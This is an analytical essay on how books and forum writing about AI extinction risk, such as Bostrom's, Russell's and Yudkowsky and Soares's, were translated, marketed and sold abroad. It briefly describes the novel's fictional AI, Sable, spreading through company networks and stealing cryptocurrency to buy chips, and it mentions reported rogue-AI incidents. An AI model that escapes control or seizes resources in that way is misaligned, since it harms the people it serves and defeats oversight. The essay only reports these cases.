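The median is a better measure because it depends on when the sixth of the eleven editions arrives, whether the eleventh takes two years or ten. If publishers kept to their announced dates, the sixth edition of *If Anyone Builds It* came out between 198 and 218 days after the original, depending on when the Korean one appeared. A typical wait was therefore about seven months, counting only languages in which a publisher had bought the book. This leaves out readers of French, who had translations of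 both Bostrom and Tegmark, and readers of Hindi and Swahili.

Censoring also distorts comparisons between the books. *If Anyone Builds It* was published in September 2025, so its record can contain only short lags so far. It is fairer to compare the books at the same age. Fifteen months after publication, *If Anyone Builds It* had eight translations. *Superintelligence* had at most six of its twelve now confirmed translations at that age, since the Korean, Czech, Bulgarian, Turkish, Brazilian and Scandinavian editions all came later. That is still an improvement, but a much smaller one than the drop in lag from 47 months to six suggests.

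### Did translation speed up after ChatGPT?

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, publishers everywhere could see that people would pay to read about AI. If this made them buy rights and translate books faster, the lag between English publication and translation should have fallen within each language. Comparing books within the same language controls for differences between languages, such as market size or the number of local translators.

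| Language | *Superintelligence* (2014) | *Human Compatible* (2019) | *If Anyone Builds It* (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgarian | 47 months | – | 6 at most |
| Portuguese | 42 or more | – | 6.5 |
| Korean | 30 to 42 | 15 to 23 | 6 to 9 |
| Japanese | – | 15 to 23 | 7 |
| Turkish | 42 or more | 15 to 23 | – |
| German | 3 to 6 | – | 9 to 12 |

In four of the five languages with an edition of the 2025 book, readers waited much less time for it than for an earlier book. The Bulgarian drop is the most striking, at 41 months or more, but Korean is more informative because all three books were translated into it. The Korean wait fell by at least seven months between Bostrom's book and Russell's, and Russell's Korean edition came out in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. ChatGPT can't have caused this early drop, which also appears in Turkish.

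A simpler explanation fits the first drop. Bostrom was little known outside philosophy in 2014, and a university press published his book. Foreign editors had to notice it before they could commission a translation, and in South Korea they probably noticed it after AlphaGo's victory in 2016. By 2019 the subject had an established audience, and Russell was already known around the world as the co-author of the standard AI textbook.

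German is the exception. Suhrkamp published Bostrom's book within six months in 2014, when few people outside the field worried about superintelligence. Droemer took at least nine months to publish *If Anyone Builds It*, a shorter and much more famous book, even though AI was by then in the news every day. The difference probably lies in the first stage of the lag, since Suhrkamp seems to have bought the rights early, while Droemer's deal was not among the eight made in July 2025.

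*If Anyone Builds It* may also just be an unusual book. It had a large publicity campaign, a title that needs no explanation, and eight foreign deals before anyone had reviewed it. *The AGI Chronicles* is some evidence that it isn't unique, since publishers in four other languages bought Roose's book before it had a publication date. But early sales don't show that the translations will appear early. If the English edition appeared as scheduled on 6 October 2026, it had been out for only 60 days on 5 December, which is shorter than even the Spanish lag.

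Suleyman's *The Coming Wave* should be a better test. It came out in September 2023, nine months after ChatGPT, and has had time to be translated into other languages, including German and Korean. But catalogues often give a translation the date of a later printing, as with Suhrkamp's Bostrom, and the German and Korean translations have no firm first-publication dates. If both appeared within about nine months of the English edition, the case for a general speed-up would be much stronger.

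The current best guess is that publishers buy AI books earlier than they used to, and that this began before ChatGPT. We don't know whether they also translate and edit faster. The Spanish publisher took at least 226 days with *If Anyone Builds It*, which doesn't suggest much hurry.

### What a late translation costs

How much readers lose by waiting for a translation depends on what is in the book, and arguments go out of date slowly. Bostrom's argument that a very capable machine could pursue goals harmful to people doesn't depend on what computers could do in 2014, so the delay didn't weaken it for a Bulgarian reader in 2018.

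Forecasts and examples age much faster. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that Go programs had reached the level of a very strong amateur and, at their recent rate of progress, might beat the world champion in about a decade. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 20 months after the book came out. People who read the book in English in 2014 saw the forecast before it failed, but Korean readers got it in 2017, after the most famous Go match in their country's history had already proved it wrong. Bostrom had underestimated the pace of progress, so the error arguably helped his case, but it might also make a reader wonder what else in the book was out of date.

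German readers may have gained something from the delay in translating *If Anyone Builds It*. By September 2026, an employee's resignation from the AI company Anthropic had set off a wide debate about extinction. On 16 September, exactly a year after the book's English edition, Stoppel (2026) took German readers through a thought experiment in *Wie könnte eine Super-KI die Menschheit auslöschen?* ("How could a super-AI wipe out humanity?"). MIRI also points to a series of incidents with rogue AI systems, and to calls by AI companies' chief executives and more than a thousand employees for a possible slowdown.

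Droemer's edition came out amid all this. Linß opens her review by saying that the subject is booming. The book's invented AI, Sable, spreads through company networks after its release and steals cryptocurrency to pay for more chips, and Linß finds it oppressive how close to reality this AI has come. A reviewer in September 2025 would have had less to compare Sable with.

That was luck, however, and it depended on events moving in the direction Yudkowsky and Soares had predicted. It also didn't help German readers during the year before the translation appeared. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the development of more capable AI, and a delay harms a call for action more than it harms a treatise. Nobody can calculate how much more, because they don't claim to know when an AI would turn on people. If they are right about the danger and it is twenty years away, a year is a modest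 loss, but if it is three years away, German readers lost a third of the time they had to respond.

The delay matters most in the countries whose support the book's plan needs. According to Linß, Yudkowsky and Soares want the most important powers, such as the United States, Britain, China and Russia, to act together, along the lines of nuclear arms agreements. MIRI called reaching a global audience "an important first step" towards the political will for that. Readers in the United States and Britain could buy the book in their own language in September 2025, but almost 15 months later there was still no sign of an edition in China or Russia. Officials and scientists in Beijing and Moscow can often read English, or have staff who do, so the delay mainly affects the general public.

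Local authors also write about AI risk without waiting for translations. In June 2026, while the Mandarin edition of Yudkowsky and Soares's book was still pending, Fudan University's *New Book Release丨Artificial Superintelligence* (2026) announced a book by Professor Yang Qingfeng on whether superintelligence is imminent and what countermeasures to take in advance. The translation, if it comes out, will therefore reach Chinese readers after a book on the subject by a Chinese scholar, when discussion has already begun.

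## Who published the translations, how they presented them and how they sold

The German publishers of *Superintelligence* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* have very different lists. Suhrkamp, which published Bostrom's book, also publishes the philosophers Theodor Adorno and Jürgen Habermas. Droemer, which published Yudkowsky and Soares's, mostly sells thrillers and popular non-fiction. Bookshops are likely to shelve the two books apart, where different customers will see them. The choice of publishers also suggests that in 2014 one German editor saw superintelligence as a subject for readers of philosophy, and that by 2026 another saw it as a subject for general readers.

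### Four kinds of publisher

The table sorts publishers mainly by what else they sell, because ownership is a poor way to sort them. Dunod, the French publisher of Bostrom and Tegmark, specialises in textbooks and technical manuals, yet it belongs to Hachette, which also owns Little, Brown, the American publisher of *If Anyone Builds It*. Einaudi, the Turin publisher of Primo Levi and Italo Calvino, belongs to Mondadori.

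| Kind of publisher | Publisher | Book | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary and philosophical | Suhrkamp | *Superintelligence* | German |
| | Misuzu Shobo | *Human Compatible* | Japanese |
| | Einaudi | *Human Compatible* | Italian |
| Science and computing | Dunod | *Superintelligence*, *Life 3.0* | French |
| | Helion | *Superintelligence* | Polish |
| | Bollati Boringhieri | *Superintelligence* | Italian |
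| Large general | Gimm-Young | *Human Compatible* | Korean |
| | Ediciones Destino (Planeta) | *If Anyone Builds It* | Spanish |
| | Droemer | *If Anyone Builds It* | German |
| Small independent | Prostor | *Superintelligence* | Czech |
| | Iztok-Zapad | *Superintelligence* | Bulgarian |
| | Buzdağı | *Human Compatible* | Turkish |

Some of these placements are debatable. Destino awards a well-known prize for Spanish fiction, so it could count as literary, but it also published Stieg Larsson's thrillers in Spanish, and Planeta's sales force sells its books. Bollati Boringhieri sells philosophy and psychoanalysis as well as science. It is in the table because the ISBN that the book site Il Libraio lists for the Italian edition begins with its prefix, 978-88-339. Bookchef, which published *Human Compatible* in Kyiv, is not in the table because it sells popular books of all sorts but is much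 smaller than Planeta.

Each kind of publisher reaches a different audience. Suhrkamp and Misuzu Shobo, a Tokyo publisher of scholarly translations, sell to people who already read demanding non-fiction, and literary editors tend to take their books seriously. Helion's regular customers are programmers, who are well placed to judge claims about software, but a shop that shelves Bostrom's book with programming manuals won't sell it to many philosophers. Small independents such as Prostor and Iztok-Zapad can take on a long, difficult book because one editor likes it, though they have little money to advertise it. A large general publisher has publicists and space on bookshops' front tables, but it needs a book that somebody can explain in a sentence.

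The same book can attract very different kinds of publishers. The notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI lists four that released *Human Compatible* in 2020 and 2021. Misuzu Shobo is a scholarly publisher, Gimm-Young is one of South Korea's biggest general publishers, Buzdağı is a small press in Ankara, and Bookchef publishes popular books. Gimm-Young chose Lee Han-eum, a prolific translator of popular science, so it probably saw the book as science for a wide public. Misuzu Shobo sold the book to much the same people who buy its philosophy titles.

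Large general publishers seem to have become more interested over time. In the table, they are none of the six publishers of *Superintelligence*, one of the four publishers of *Human Compatible*, and both publishers of *If Anyone Builds It*.

The trend may have more to do with the books than with the years. *Superintelligence* is a dense work from a university press, and a foreign publisher of bestsellers had little reason to consider it in 2014. *If Anyone Builds It* is short and came from Little, Brown in America and Penguin in Britain, so it reached foreign editors as a mass-market title. But the market may also have changed after 2021. *Human Compatible* is slight evidence for this, because it too came from a large trade publisher in English, yet only one of its four publishers in the table is a large general one.

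Two publishers are weak evidence, however. MIRI's updates don't name the publishers of the other six translations of *If Anyone Builds It*, and a small independent would be no surprise in Bulgaria, for example. The Italian *Human Compatible* also breaks the pattern. Einaudi published it, as Russell (2025), more than two years after ChatGPT, when every large publisher in Italy must have been looking for books on AI, so literary houses were clearly still interested in the subject. The clearest evidence of a shift is a single case, the German one, in which language and country stay the same.

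### Titles

Publishers usually choose their own titles for translations, because a phrase that works in English may mean nothing in another language. The table shows the titles of two books in seven languages, translated literally back into English.

| Book | Language | Published title | Literal meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Human Compatible* | Turkish | *İnsanlık için Yapay Zekâ: Yapay Zekâ ve Kontrol Problemi* | Artificial Intelligence for Humanity: Artificial Intelligence and the Control Problem |
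| | Korean | 어떻게 인간과 공존하는 인공지능을 만들 것인가 | How Will We Make Artificial Intelligence That Coexists with Humans? |
| | Japanese | AI新生 | AI Reborn |
| | Ukrainian | *Сумісний з людиною. Штучний інтелект і проблема контролю* | Compatible with a Human. Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control |
| *If Anyone Builds It* | Spanish | *Si alguien la crea, todos moriremos* | If Anyone Creates It, We Will All Die |
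| | Dutch | *Als iemand dit bouwt, gaat iedereen dood* | If Anyone Builds This, Everyone Dies |
| | German | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | (English title kept) |

"Human compatible" plays on a phrase from the computer trade, where a compatible machine could run another company's software. Of the four publishers in the table, only Bookchef kept the wordplay. Einaudi seems to have kept it too, since the file name of its sample chapter includes the Italian words for "compatible" and "man".

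Gimm-Young turned the title into a practical question about how to build AI, which presupposes that people will build it. That suits Russell's book, which proposes designing machines that are unsure what people want and therefore defer to them. Misuzu Shobo's main title, *AI Reborn*, contains no hint of danger, and a browser could take the book for a history of the field's recovery or for something cheerful. Russell's English subtitle, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, would correct that impression, and the Turkish and Ukrainian publishers kept it. The centre's notice lists no subtitle for the Japanese or Korean edition.

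*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a complete sentence that states the book's thesis, so a publisher has much less room to change it. Destino changed "everyone" to "we", which includes the reader among the dead. On its own, *todos moriremos* ("we will all die") is also what Spanish speakers say about mortality in general, so the first half of the title has to make clear what would cause the deaths.

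The Dutch publisher's title uses *doodgaan*, the everyday verb for dying, which suits the bluntness of the English title. The sales copy at Hoeksteen Boekhandel ends with the same sentence, but with the more formal verb *sterven* and "it" instead of "this". Whoever wrote the copy probably translated the last line of the American blurb without checking it against the Dutch cover.

Droemer kept the English title. The bookseller Schweitzer lists the book under that title with a German description, and Linß uses it in her review. The title was well known by September 2026, so Droemer may have thought a translation would lose that recognition. Keeping it has drawbacks, though. The picture caption in Linß's review gets the title wrong, as "everybody dies". The English title also makes the book look like an import in a German shop, so some customers who would happily have read it in German will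 pass it by.

The subtitle varies more between editions than the title does. The British subtitle presents Yudkowsky and Soares's book as a case against superintelligent AI, while the American one says that superhuman AI would kill everybody. Planeta describes the Spanish edition as an urgent appeal "to put the brakes on the race towards superintelligence". The German description opens with the question of whether we will survive superintelligence and calls the book a wake-up call.

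### What the sales copy asks of readers

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop companies from building superintelligence. Some publishers mention this in their descriptions of the book, but others don't.

Penguin's copy for the British edition of Yudkowsky and Soares's book is the plainest. It reports that they compare superintelligence to "a global suicide bomb" and demand that work on it stop at once. The German copy is nearly as direct. It describes their demand for an immediate stop to the escalation of AI as radical, and promises an explanation of why conventional regulation is bound to fail.

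The American promotional copy is vaguer about the remedy. On the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares say that it is not too late to change course and that the book explains what survival would take. They are much more definite about the danger, writing that a superintelligence "would crush us" and that the contest wouldn't even be close.

Planeta dropped the line about being crushed. It tells Spanish readers that the slightest deviation is enough for these machines to develop goals that conflict with ours, and that there is still time to slow down and design policies that guarantee our safety. Its solution is to act now so that AI becomes an ally and not a threat. This is a strange way to sell the book, because Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody should build a superintelligence, since nobody knows how to make one an ally with anything like current methods. A buyer who believed Planeta's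 description would expect a book closer to Russell's.

The Dutch promotional copy presents the book as an explanation for people who sense that AI is "something big" but have never been told clearly what is at stake. It starts with how modern AI grows out of billions of parameters that its makers don't understand, then promises a story that reads like a tech thriller and is based on properties of today's systems. The description is accurate, and it may be the best one for getting a doubtful person to open the book, but it makes no demands and doesn't mention that the authors want an international ban.

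Short summaries can distort a book's message even when the publisher describes it clearly. The line above Linß's review says the book argues "for more regulation", while the German sales copy says it explains why ordinary regulation must fail. The two are compatible if a worldwide halt counts as regulation, but most German newspaper readers will think of something closer to the European Union's AI rules, which allow companies to keep building.

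Few of the French and Italian publishers' customers had heard of Bostrom, so both publishers presented *Superintelligence* by referring to someone more famous. Dunod, the French publisher, begins with the novelist Isaac Asimov and uses his three laws of robotics from 1942 to introduce the idea that people must build control into AI at the deepest level. French science fiction readers will recognise the reference, but it is a little misleading, because Bostrom discusses Asimov's laws as an example of how badly simple rules work.

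The Italian description at Il Libraio begins with an open letter from January 2015 that Bostrom signed alongside the physicist Stephen Hawking. It assures readers that he signed because of a straightforward philosophical argument, not out of nostalgia or hostility to machines. It praises AI as one of humanity's greatest promises before it mentions the "threatening cloud" above it. It also wrongly credits Bostrom with being the first to see that cloud. Barrat's *Our Final Invention* came out a year before his book, and Yudkowsky had been writing about the danger for more than a decade.

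By 2026 publishers no longer needed to mention Asimov or Hawking to market a book on AI risk. In its marketing copy, the German publisher recommends *If Anyone Builds It* to readers of Bostrom and Tegmark, as if readers already know both names. Earlier translations gave later publishers familiar books to compare new ones to, a benefit that sales figures wouldn't show.

A translation can be much more faithful than the sales copy advertising it. The table of contents on Dunod's page lists fifteen chapters that match Bostrom's English ones in order, so the French edition appears to be complete. The translator mostly kept the chapter titles close to the original, though where Bostrom asks whether the default outcome is doom, the French asks whether it is the Apocalypse. Einaudi has put the opening of the Italian translation of Russell's book online. In it, Russell asks the leading figures of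 AI what happens if they succeed, and recalls that his 1995 textbook with Peter Norvig ended on the same question.

None of the Spanish, Dutch or German sales texts for *If Anyone Builds It* advertises a new preface, by a local writer or by the authors. Publishers usually advertise a preface they have paid for, so these editions probably don't have one.

### Endorsements

Planeta's press sheet quotes three people, two of whom qualify their praise for the book. Marta Peirano, a journalist who writes about technology and power, finds it very interesting "even if you don't agree with its conclusion". Jaime Sevilla, the director of the research group Epoch AI, calls it a provocative essay that is wrong to predict human extinction but right about the challenge posed by the arrival of advanced AI systems with goals of their own. The third, the philosopher Hugo Viciana, recommends it without reservation.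 He points out that even the engineers who build these systems don't fully understand them, and thinks the book explains why this should worry us.

The publisher's decision to advertise the book with a quotation from Sevilla rejecting the claim in its title is odd, but the American campaign did something similar. Yudkowsky and Soares quote eight people on their website, including Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's joint AI centre. Shanahan is sceptical that AI is heading towards human extinction, but he wants precautions anyway. Unlike Sevilla, he allows that his scepticism may be a failure of imagination.

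One of the eight American endorsers expresses doubt about extinction, compared with one of the three Spanish ones, or two if Peirano's remark counts. With only three Spanish names, the difference could easily be chance. The lists may also reflect whom the publishers were trying to reassure. The American list includes a former Department of Homeland Security official, a leading computer security expert and Shanahan, so it seems aimed at policymakers. Planeta's press sheet is for journalists, and it quotes three people whom Spanish journalists could call for a comment in Spanish. It doesn't show whether the same quotations are on the cover.

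Planeta may have been right to quote Sevilla. Readers may suspect that only fanatics believe a prediction that everyone will die, and a recommendation from a respected researcher who rejects the prediction is a good answer to that. His two lines also inform buyers better than unmixed praise would, because they show that an expert can share the authors' worry about machines with their own goals and still reject the forecast.

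The Dutch publisher promoted the book mostly with praise from abroad. Hoeksteen Boekhandel's page quotes the *Guardian* and two endorsements from the English campaign, by the actor Stephen Fry and the physicist Max Tegmark. The only Dutch source quoted is the newspaper *de Volkskrant*, which says the book stands out among the fast-growing number of AI books for being uncompromising. In English, Fry calls it the most important book he has read for years and says he wants to stand over every political and corporate leader until they have read it. The Dutch version keeps the part about the leaders but omits "the most important", perhaps because Tegmark says much the same in the next quotation.

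The German marketing copy quotes only Yishan Wong, a former chief executive of Reddit, who calls the book the best simple explanation of the problem he has ever read. Few German readers will know his name. Many German professors could have endorsed or attacked the book, and a local name would probably have helped it more. For the French *Superintelligence*, Dunod instead quotes the French press: *Le Monde* on Bostrom's search for technical ways to avoid the worst, and the psychology magazine *Cerveau & Psycho*, which found the book fascinating.

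### The online supplement

Much of the material that Yudkowsky and Soares prepared for their book is online rather than in the book. East Carolina University's library record notes that the English edition has QR codes with web addresses at the end of each chapter. These lead to pages that answer common questions about the chapter and discuss it further.

At roughly 275 words a page, the 272-page British paperback comes to about 75,000 words, so the 150,000 to 300,000 words that MIRI planned for the supplement would make it two to four times as long as the book:

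150,000 ÷ 75,000 = 2, and 300,000 ÷ 75,000 = 4

Foreign publishers refused to print codes that led to an English-language website. This is understandable, since someone who buys a book in Bulgarian doesn't want a link to 200,000 words of English. A translated edition could therefore include the codes only if the website had already been translated, and the book deals didn't pay for that.

The cost explains why no publisher volunteered. If a professional translator charges 10 cents a word, the supplement would cost $15,000 to $30,000 per language, or $120,000 to $240,000 for the eight languages MIRI first hoped to cover. Even $15,000 is several times the €2,700 that a small publisher might pay for the rights to a book. A language model could translate it for a few dollars, but MIRI didn't want to send thousands of people to hundreds of pages that nobody on its staff could check.

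According to MIRI's *Resources for Introduction*, the book stands on its own and covers the entire core argument. The supplement is for people with a specific question or objection that the book didn't have room for, and MIRI advises against reading it from end to end. Foreign readers whom the book persuades therefore miss little without the supplement, but those with an objection miss the reply to it, and they are presumably the readers MIRI most wanted to reach.

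The supplement also has a draft treaty, for which MIRI thanks its Technical Governance Team. The book's plan depends on countries such as China and Russia, so the treaty is the part that most needs translating.

No translation of the supplement has turned up in any language. The nearest thing to one is a plan by Tlön, a group that translates writing on effective altruism and related subjects. A copy of its project page lists the book's appendices as "in preparation" in Italian, Russian and Spanish. The page is undated, so the work may since have finished or stalled.

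Even if Tlön finishes all three, the copies already sold in Spain and Italy may have no codes linking to them. A publisher can add the codes only when it reprints the book. Until then, readers would have to find the website on their own, and most people who finish a book don't look for its appendices.

### Sales

No sales figures have turned up for any translated edition in Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean or Spanish, and publishers seldom release them. MIRI, the organization behind *If Anyone Builds It*, gave no number of copies sold in any language, including English, in its June newsletter. The newsletter did report that *The AI Doc*, a documentary MIRI had no part in producing, sold around 80,000 cinema tickets in ten days.

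What publishers do release is easy to mistake for sales. The print run is the number of copies a publisher makes, and it reflects a guess about demand. Copies shipped are those it sends to shops, which in many countries can return whatever they don't sell. Only copies sold have reached a customer:

copies sold = copies shipped − copies returned − copies still in the shops

Suppose a publisher prints 5,000 copies and ships 4,000 to shops. If the shops return 1,200 and still have 300 unsold, readers have bought 2,500. The publisher could truthfully advertise "5,000 copies in print", but anyone who reported that figure as sales would be doubling the real number.

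Bestseller ranks have a different weakness, since they only compare a book with others on sale that week. The same number of copies can therefore earn a higher place in a quiet week than in a busy one. A book also ranks higher when its sales are concentrated in a single week. MIRI reports that *If Anyone Builds It* reached numbers 8 and 7 on *New York Times* lists shortly after its release. Yudkowsky and Soares had offered two online events, one of them with the popular blogger Tim Urban, to people who ordered early and provided proof of purchase. MIRI later told its supporters that the book might never have made the list without their help.

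There is nothing improper about this, but it makes the American rank a poor standard for judging the translations, which had no comparable network of loyal readers behind them. In March 2026 MIRI was still asking whether anyone knew people who could promote the book in the countries where it was coming out. A Dutch edition that sold steadily for a year could reach more readers per capita than the American one without ever appearing on a bestseller list.

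Giveaways make the sales figures even harder to interpret, because free copies are weak evidence of how many people would have paid. In the autumn of 2026, MIRI gave away 1,000 e-books of the English edition. For a translation into a small language, that many copies could be a third of the first printing.

That leaves readers' ratings, which are public and come with a number. On Apple Books the English edition of Yudkowsky and Soares has 78 ratings, with an average of 4.7 out of 5. To get from ratings to sales, one has to know what share of buyers leave a rating:

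copies sold = number of ratings ÷ share of buyers who rate

Apple has sold 3,900 copies if one buyer in 50 rates the book, or 39,000 if one in 500 does. Nobody outside Apple knows which estimate is closer, and most people buy their books elsewhere.

Comparing two editions looks safer, because the unknown share might cancel out. Imagine that the Dutch e-book had 8 ratings. If Dutch and American customers were equally likely to leave one, the Dutch edition would have sold about a tenth as many copies on Apple Books:

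8 ÷ 78 = 0.10

Two reasonable adjustments would quadruple the estimate of Dutch sales relative to American sales, from a tenth to two fifths. If Dutch customers rated books half as often as American customers, the Dutch edition would have sold a fifth as many copies as the American one. If it had also been out for half as long, its sales per month would be two fifths of the American edition's.

Rating totals on Douban, where many Chinese readers rate books, would be a worse measure of sales. Users can rate a book they borrowed, downloaded illegally or read in English, so the totals measure attention instead. *If Anyone Builds It* also has no mainland edition to compare yet.

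Reprints are better evidence of sales, because a publisher spends its own money on them. Suhrkamp printed *Superintelligence* again in April 2016, about a year and a half after the first German edition. Either the first printing was running out or Suhrkamp thought a new format would sell, so it must have been fairly satisfied with sales. Planeta's second date for the Spanish *If Anyone Builds It*, 24 April 2026, is 51 days after the first. This would indicate a very good start in Spain if the second date is for a reprint, but not if it is for another format that Planeta had already planned.

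Without sales figures, the total can only be estimated roughly. If each of the eight translated editions of *If Anyone Builds It* had a first printing of 3,000 copies, which is normal for a small language but surely too low for Spanish or Japanese, the total would be 24,000 copies. That is less than a third of the number of tickets *The AI Doc* sold in ten days. The true total could be several times higher, but it is unlikely to be in the millions unless one of the translations became a bestseller and nobody reported it in English.

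Competing books offer another hint of demand, at least in Japan. Kodansha, one of the country's largest publishers, promotes a book on superintelligence by denying that "humanity will go extinct through superintelligent AI". Publishers don't usually use sales copy to contradict an idea their customers have never heard. *AIは本当に危険* ("Is AI really dangerous?"), a page on the Japanese publisher's book site 日経BOOKプラス, lists five books that a former technical consultant at Google recommends for people with "AI anxiety", on subjects that range from human extinction to the state of the industry. Japanese publishers evidently think there are enough anxious readers to sell to. This doesn't show that those readers bought Yudkowsky and Soares's book, since they could have picked up the idea from the news.

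## Forum writing: what was translated, by whom and with what money

The evidence on translations of forum posts comes mostly from lists that translators kept for one another and from the accounts of an American funder that put out a call for translators in 2022. Forum posts have no foreign rights or print runs, so there are no trade notices or catalogues to search.

### What volunteers chose

LessWrong's list of volunteer translations, which the Alignment Forum also hosts, covers nine languages and names 64 translated essays in seven of them.

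| Language | Essays named | Larger projects |
|---|---|---|
| German | 26 | – |
| Spanish | 15 | – |
| Indonesian | 9 | – |
| Polish | 7 | – |
| Hebrew | 4 | *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* |
| French | 2 | – |
| Italian | 1 | A new attempt at all the main essay series |
| Russian | 0 | A whole site of posts; *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* |
| Slovak | 0 | An e-book on changing one's mind; other articles |

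Most of the 64 deal with evidence, bias or how to argue about politics. The German ones include four posts on how to fix science, and the Indonesian ones include an introduction to Bayes's theorem, the rule for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. The novel in the table is Yudkowsky's very long fan fiction, in which Harry Potter applies the scientific method to magic. Volunteers finished translating it into both Russian and Hebrew, which suggests that they enjoyed it.

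None of the 64 is about AI risk. The closest are a Polish cartoon guide to Löb's theorem and the Hebrew version of "Meditations on Moloch", an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. Löb's theorem is a result in logic that MIRI's researchers used in thinking about machines that reason about themselves. "Meditations on Moloch" describes how competition pushes everyone towards outcomes nobody wants, and discusses superintelligence near the end.

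An AI text appeared on the list once, for a day. On 21 January 2023, Renata Azevedo added her Portuguese translation of "AI Safety from First Principles", researcher Richard Ngo's introduction to the case for worrying about AI. She removed the entry the next day, according to LessWrong's edit history for the list. Perhaps the text wasn't public yet, since a spreadsheet from the same period lists one version of it as finished but unpublished.

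It is tempting to conclude that volunteers avoided AI. Suppose one in twenty of the posts worth translating had been about AI. The chance of finding none in 64 independent picks would be small:

0.95⁶⁴ ≈ 0.04

But the essays weren't chosen independently. The Spanish translators worked through a numbered series, so their fifteen essays mostly reflect one decision about where to start. If each of the seven languages counts as a single decision, the chance of finding no AI essays is 0.95⁷, or about 70 per cent. The list is also old. Its dated additions in Polish and German are from 2015 and 2017, when much less of LessWrong was about AI than now. The lack of AI essays is therefore weak evidence of what volunteers were willing to translate, but good evidence of what readers of the list could find.

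Volunteers elsewhere did translate AI texts. The EA Forum's index has about 80 posts by the group EA Italy, mostly from the winter of 2022–23, and eight of them are about AI. One of the eight is a reading list on AI risk, with a note in its title that the readings are in English. EA Japan posted at least six AI texts in August 2023. Both groups were working through the EA Handbook, an introductory course with a section on AI. A volunteer translating a whole syllabus will translate the AI readings whether or not they are favourites, so the person who compiled the English syllabus chose the texts.

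LessWrong.ru also has a Russian translation that the list omits, of "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks", a long paper by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside. The list doesn't cover Chinese, but the translators into Chinese seem to have been people who already worked on AI. Concordia, an organisation that promotes AI safety in China, translated some alignment texts to advertise a series of lectures in 2021 and 2022. The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of technical research, also had a Chinese version.

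These translations may not have found many readers. In *Tapatakt's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread kept by the Russian translator Tapatakt, a volunteer describes spending more than a year translating the Sequences, Yudkowsky's main series of essays, into Slovak. People shared the translation on social networks, "and the ultimate result was... nothing". The few Slovaks who came to a meet-up had found the community in English and hadn't read the translation. The volunteer suspects that hardly anyone is both able to debate AI safety and unable to read English.

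Another participant in the thread replied that people who read English well may still prefer their own language outside work, when they are most open to a new subject. The Slovak result doesn't settle the question, because people who attend a LessWrong meet-up are the ones who would have read LessWrong. A Brazilian organiser reported that most members there had discovered effective altruism through English sources, often while studying abroad, but that the Portuguese texts helped them connect with one another.

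### The case for waiting

In *Why not to rush to translate effective altruism into other languages*, Benjamin Todd (2018), a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, advised delaying most translation, and delaying longest where the language, culture and politics differ most. He had lived in China for almost a year and had overseen research on how to introduce effective altruism there. He thought translating into French was fairly safe and that Chinese, Japanese, Russian and Arabic should come last. He was writing about the whole movement, not only its work on AI, but largely the same people translated both.

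Todd's argument starts from how hard it is to undo a first impression. 80,000 Hours was once known for "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate the money. It later said many times that this usually wasn't the best option, but many people still thought it was the charity's main idea. Old articles stay online, and readers seldom check whether an idea has changed. Todd calls this "lock in". It had already happened in English, but it could still be avoided in languages that had no material yet.

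Key terms are also hard to translate. The first Chinese name for effective altruism, 有效利他主义, implied great self-sacrifice, sounded foreign, and resembled the name of a political ideology, which the government might not like. One candidate for "existential risk", 生存危机, differs by one character from 生化危机, the Chinese title of the video game *Resident Evil*. A translator needs to know the movement well and write well in the local language, and Todd thought very few people could do both.

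Even a perfect translation would reproduce the original's faults. Todd's example was *Doing Good Better*, which he thought focused too much on charity and global health. By 2018 he and his colleagues considered global catastrophic risks and new technologies more urgent. This part of his argument bears most directly on AI, because early translators had mostly early books to work from, and those books covered AI the least.

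Finally, Todd thought that complicated ideas travel better in conversation, where a speaker notices a misunderstanding at once. He also thought that a few committed people achieve more than many casual ones. Someone who puts in ten times the effort and uses it ten times as well has a hundred times the impact:

10 × 10 = 100

The tens are illustrative, but a survey of the movement had found that personal referral brought in more people than any other route.

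Todd therefore recommended that organisers begin with friends and small events, build a group of about 100 people, and then test written material on them before publishing it. He preferred new writing by locals to translation. A Chinese introduction, for instance, might quote Mozi, who taught universal concern for others around 400 BC, instead of the Australian philosopher Peter Singer.

One commenter on Todd's post gave some evidence for lock-in from the Effective Altruism Foundation's experience in Germany and Switzerland, where *Doing Good Better* and a book by Singer had come out in German while most of the advanced material stayed in English. The foundation then found it hard to persuade anyone that the movement was about more than donating, and German-language articles kept bringing up Singer's views on infanticide.

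David Moss, another commenter, pointed out that most of the argument is about mass publicity, and that a group can translate a text without publicising it. He knew organisers who wanted something in their own language to read with a dozen people. On accuracy, he argued against Todd that if a faithful translation of *Doing Good Better* would mislead people, then asking newcomers around the world to write their own versions should mislead them more. Todd answered that in practice people who translate texts also put them online.

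A Chinese commenter living in the West complicated the political premise. The commenter broadly agreed with Todd but warned that the authorities closely watched recruitment by foreign social movements. About ten years earlier, missionary friends had told the commenter that police monitored their meetings, which stayed below 20 people, and sometimes harassed them. If officials treated effective altruists the same way, quiet personal outreach could be more dangerous than an article on a website.

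Waiting also has drawbacks. An organiser of the Czech group said its core members could have been founding companies or working in finance, and might have drifted off if told to hold back. Attending a conference in Oxford to build the connections Todd recommended would have cost this organiser, on an academic salary, more than a month's disposable income. The Czech press coverage had turned out reasonably well, with one exception.

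In January 2022 Todd wrote that he might have been too negative about smaller, culturally closer countries, and that he now favoured expansion more than he had. He still wanted to assemble a capable team of native speakers first and then invest heavily, rather than make piecemeal efforts.

### The 2022 call for translators

In August 2022, Eli Rose of Open Philanthropy offered funding for large-scale translation of web content on AI safety, effective altruism, rationality and related subjects. Rose worked on the organisation's programme to bring more people into the field of global catastrophic risks. The offer did not cover books, although Rose thought translating them could be very valuable.

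Rose asked applicants to imagine a translator as a miniature copy of the author. Nate Soares spent some hours writing his essay "On Caring", and it gathered readers for years. Someone who translated it into French would get some fraction of that effect without needing to write as well as Soares. The translator would also have hindsight, and could pick the one piece in a hundred that turned out best.

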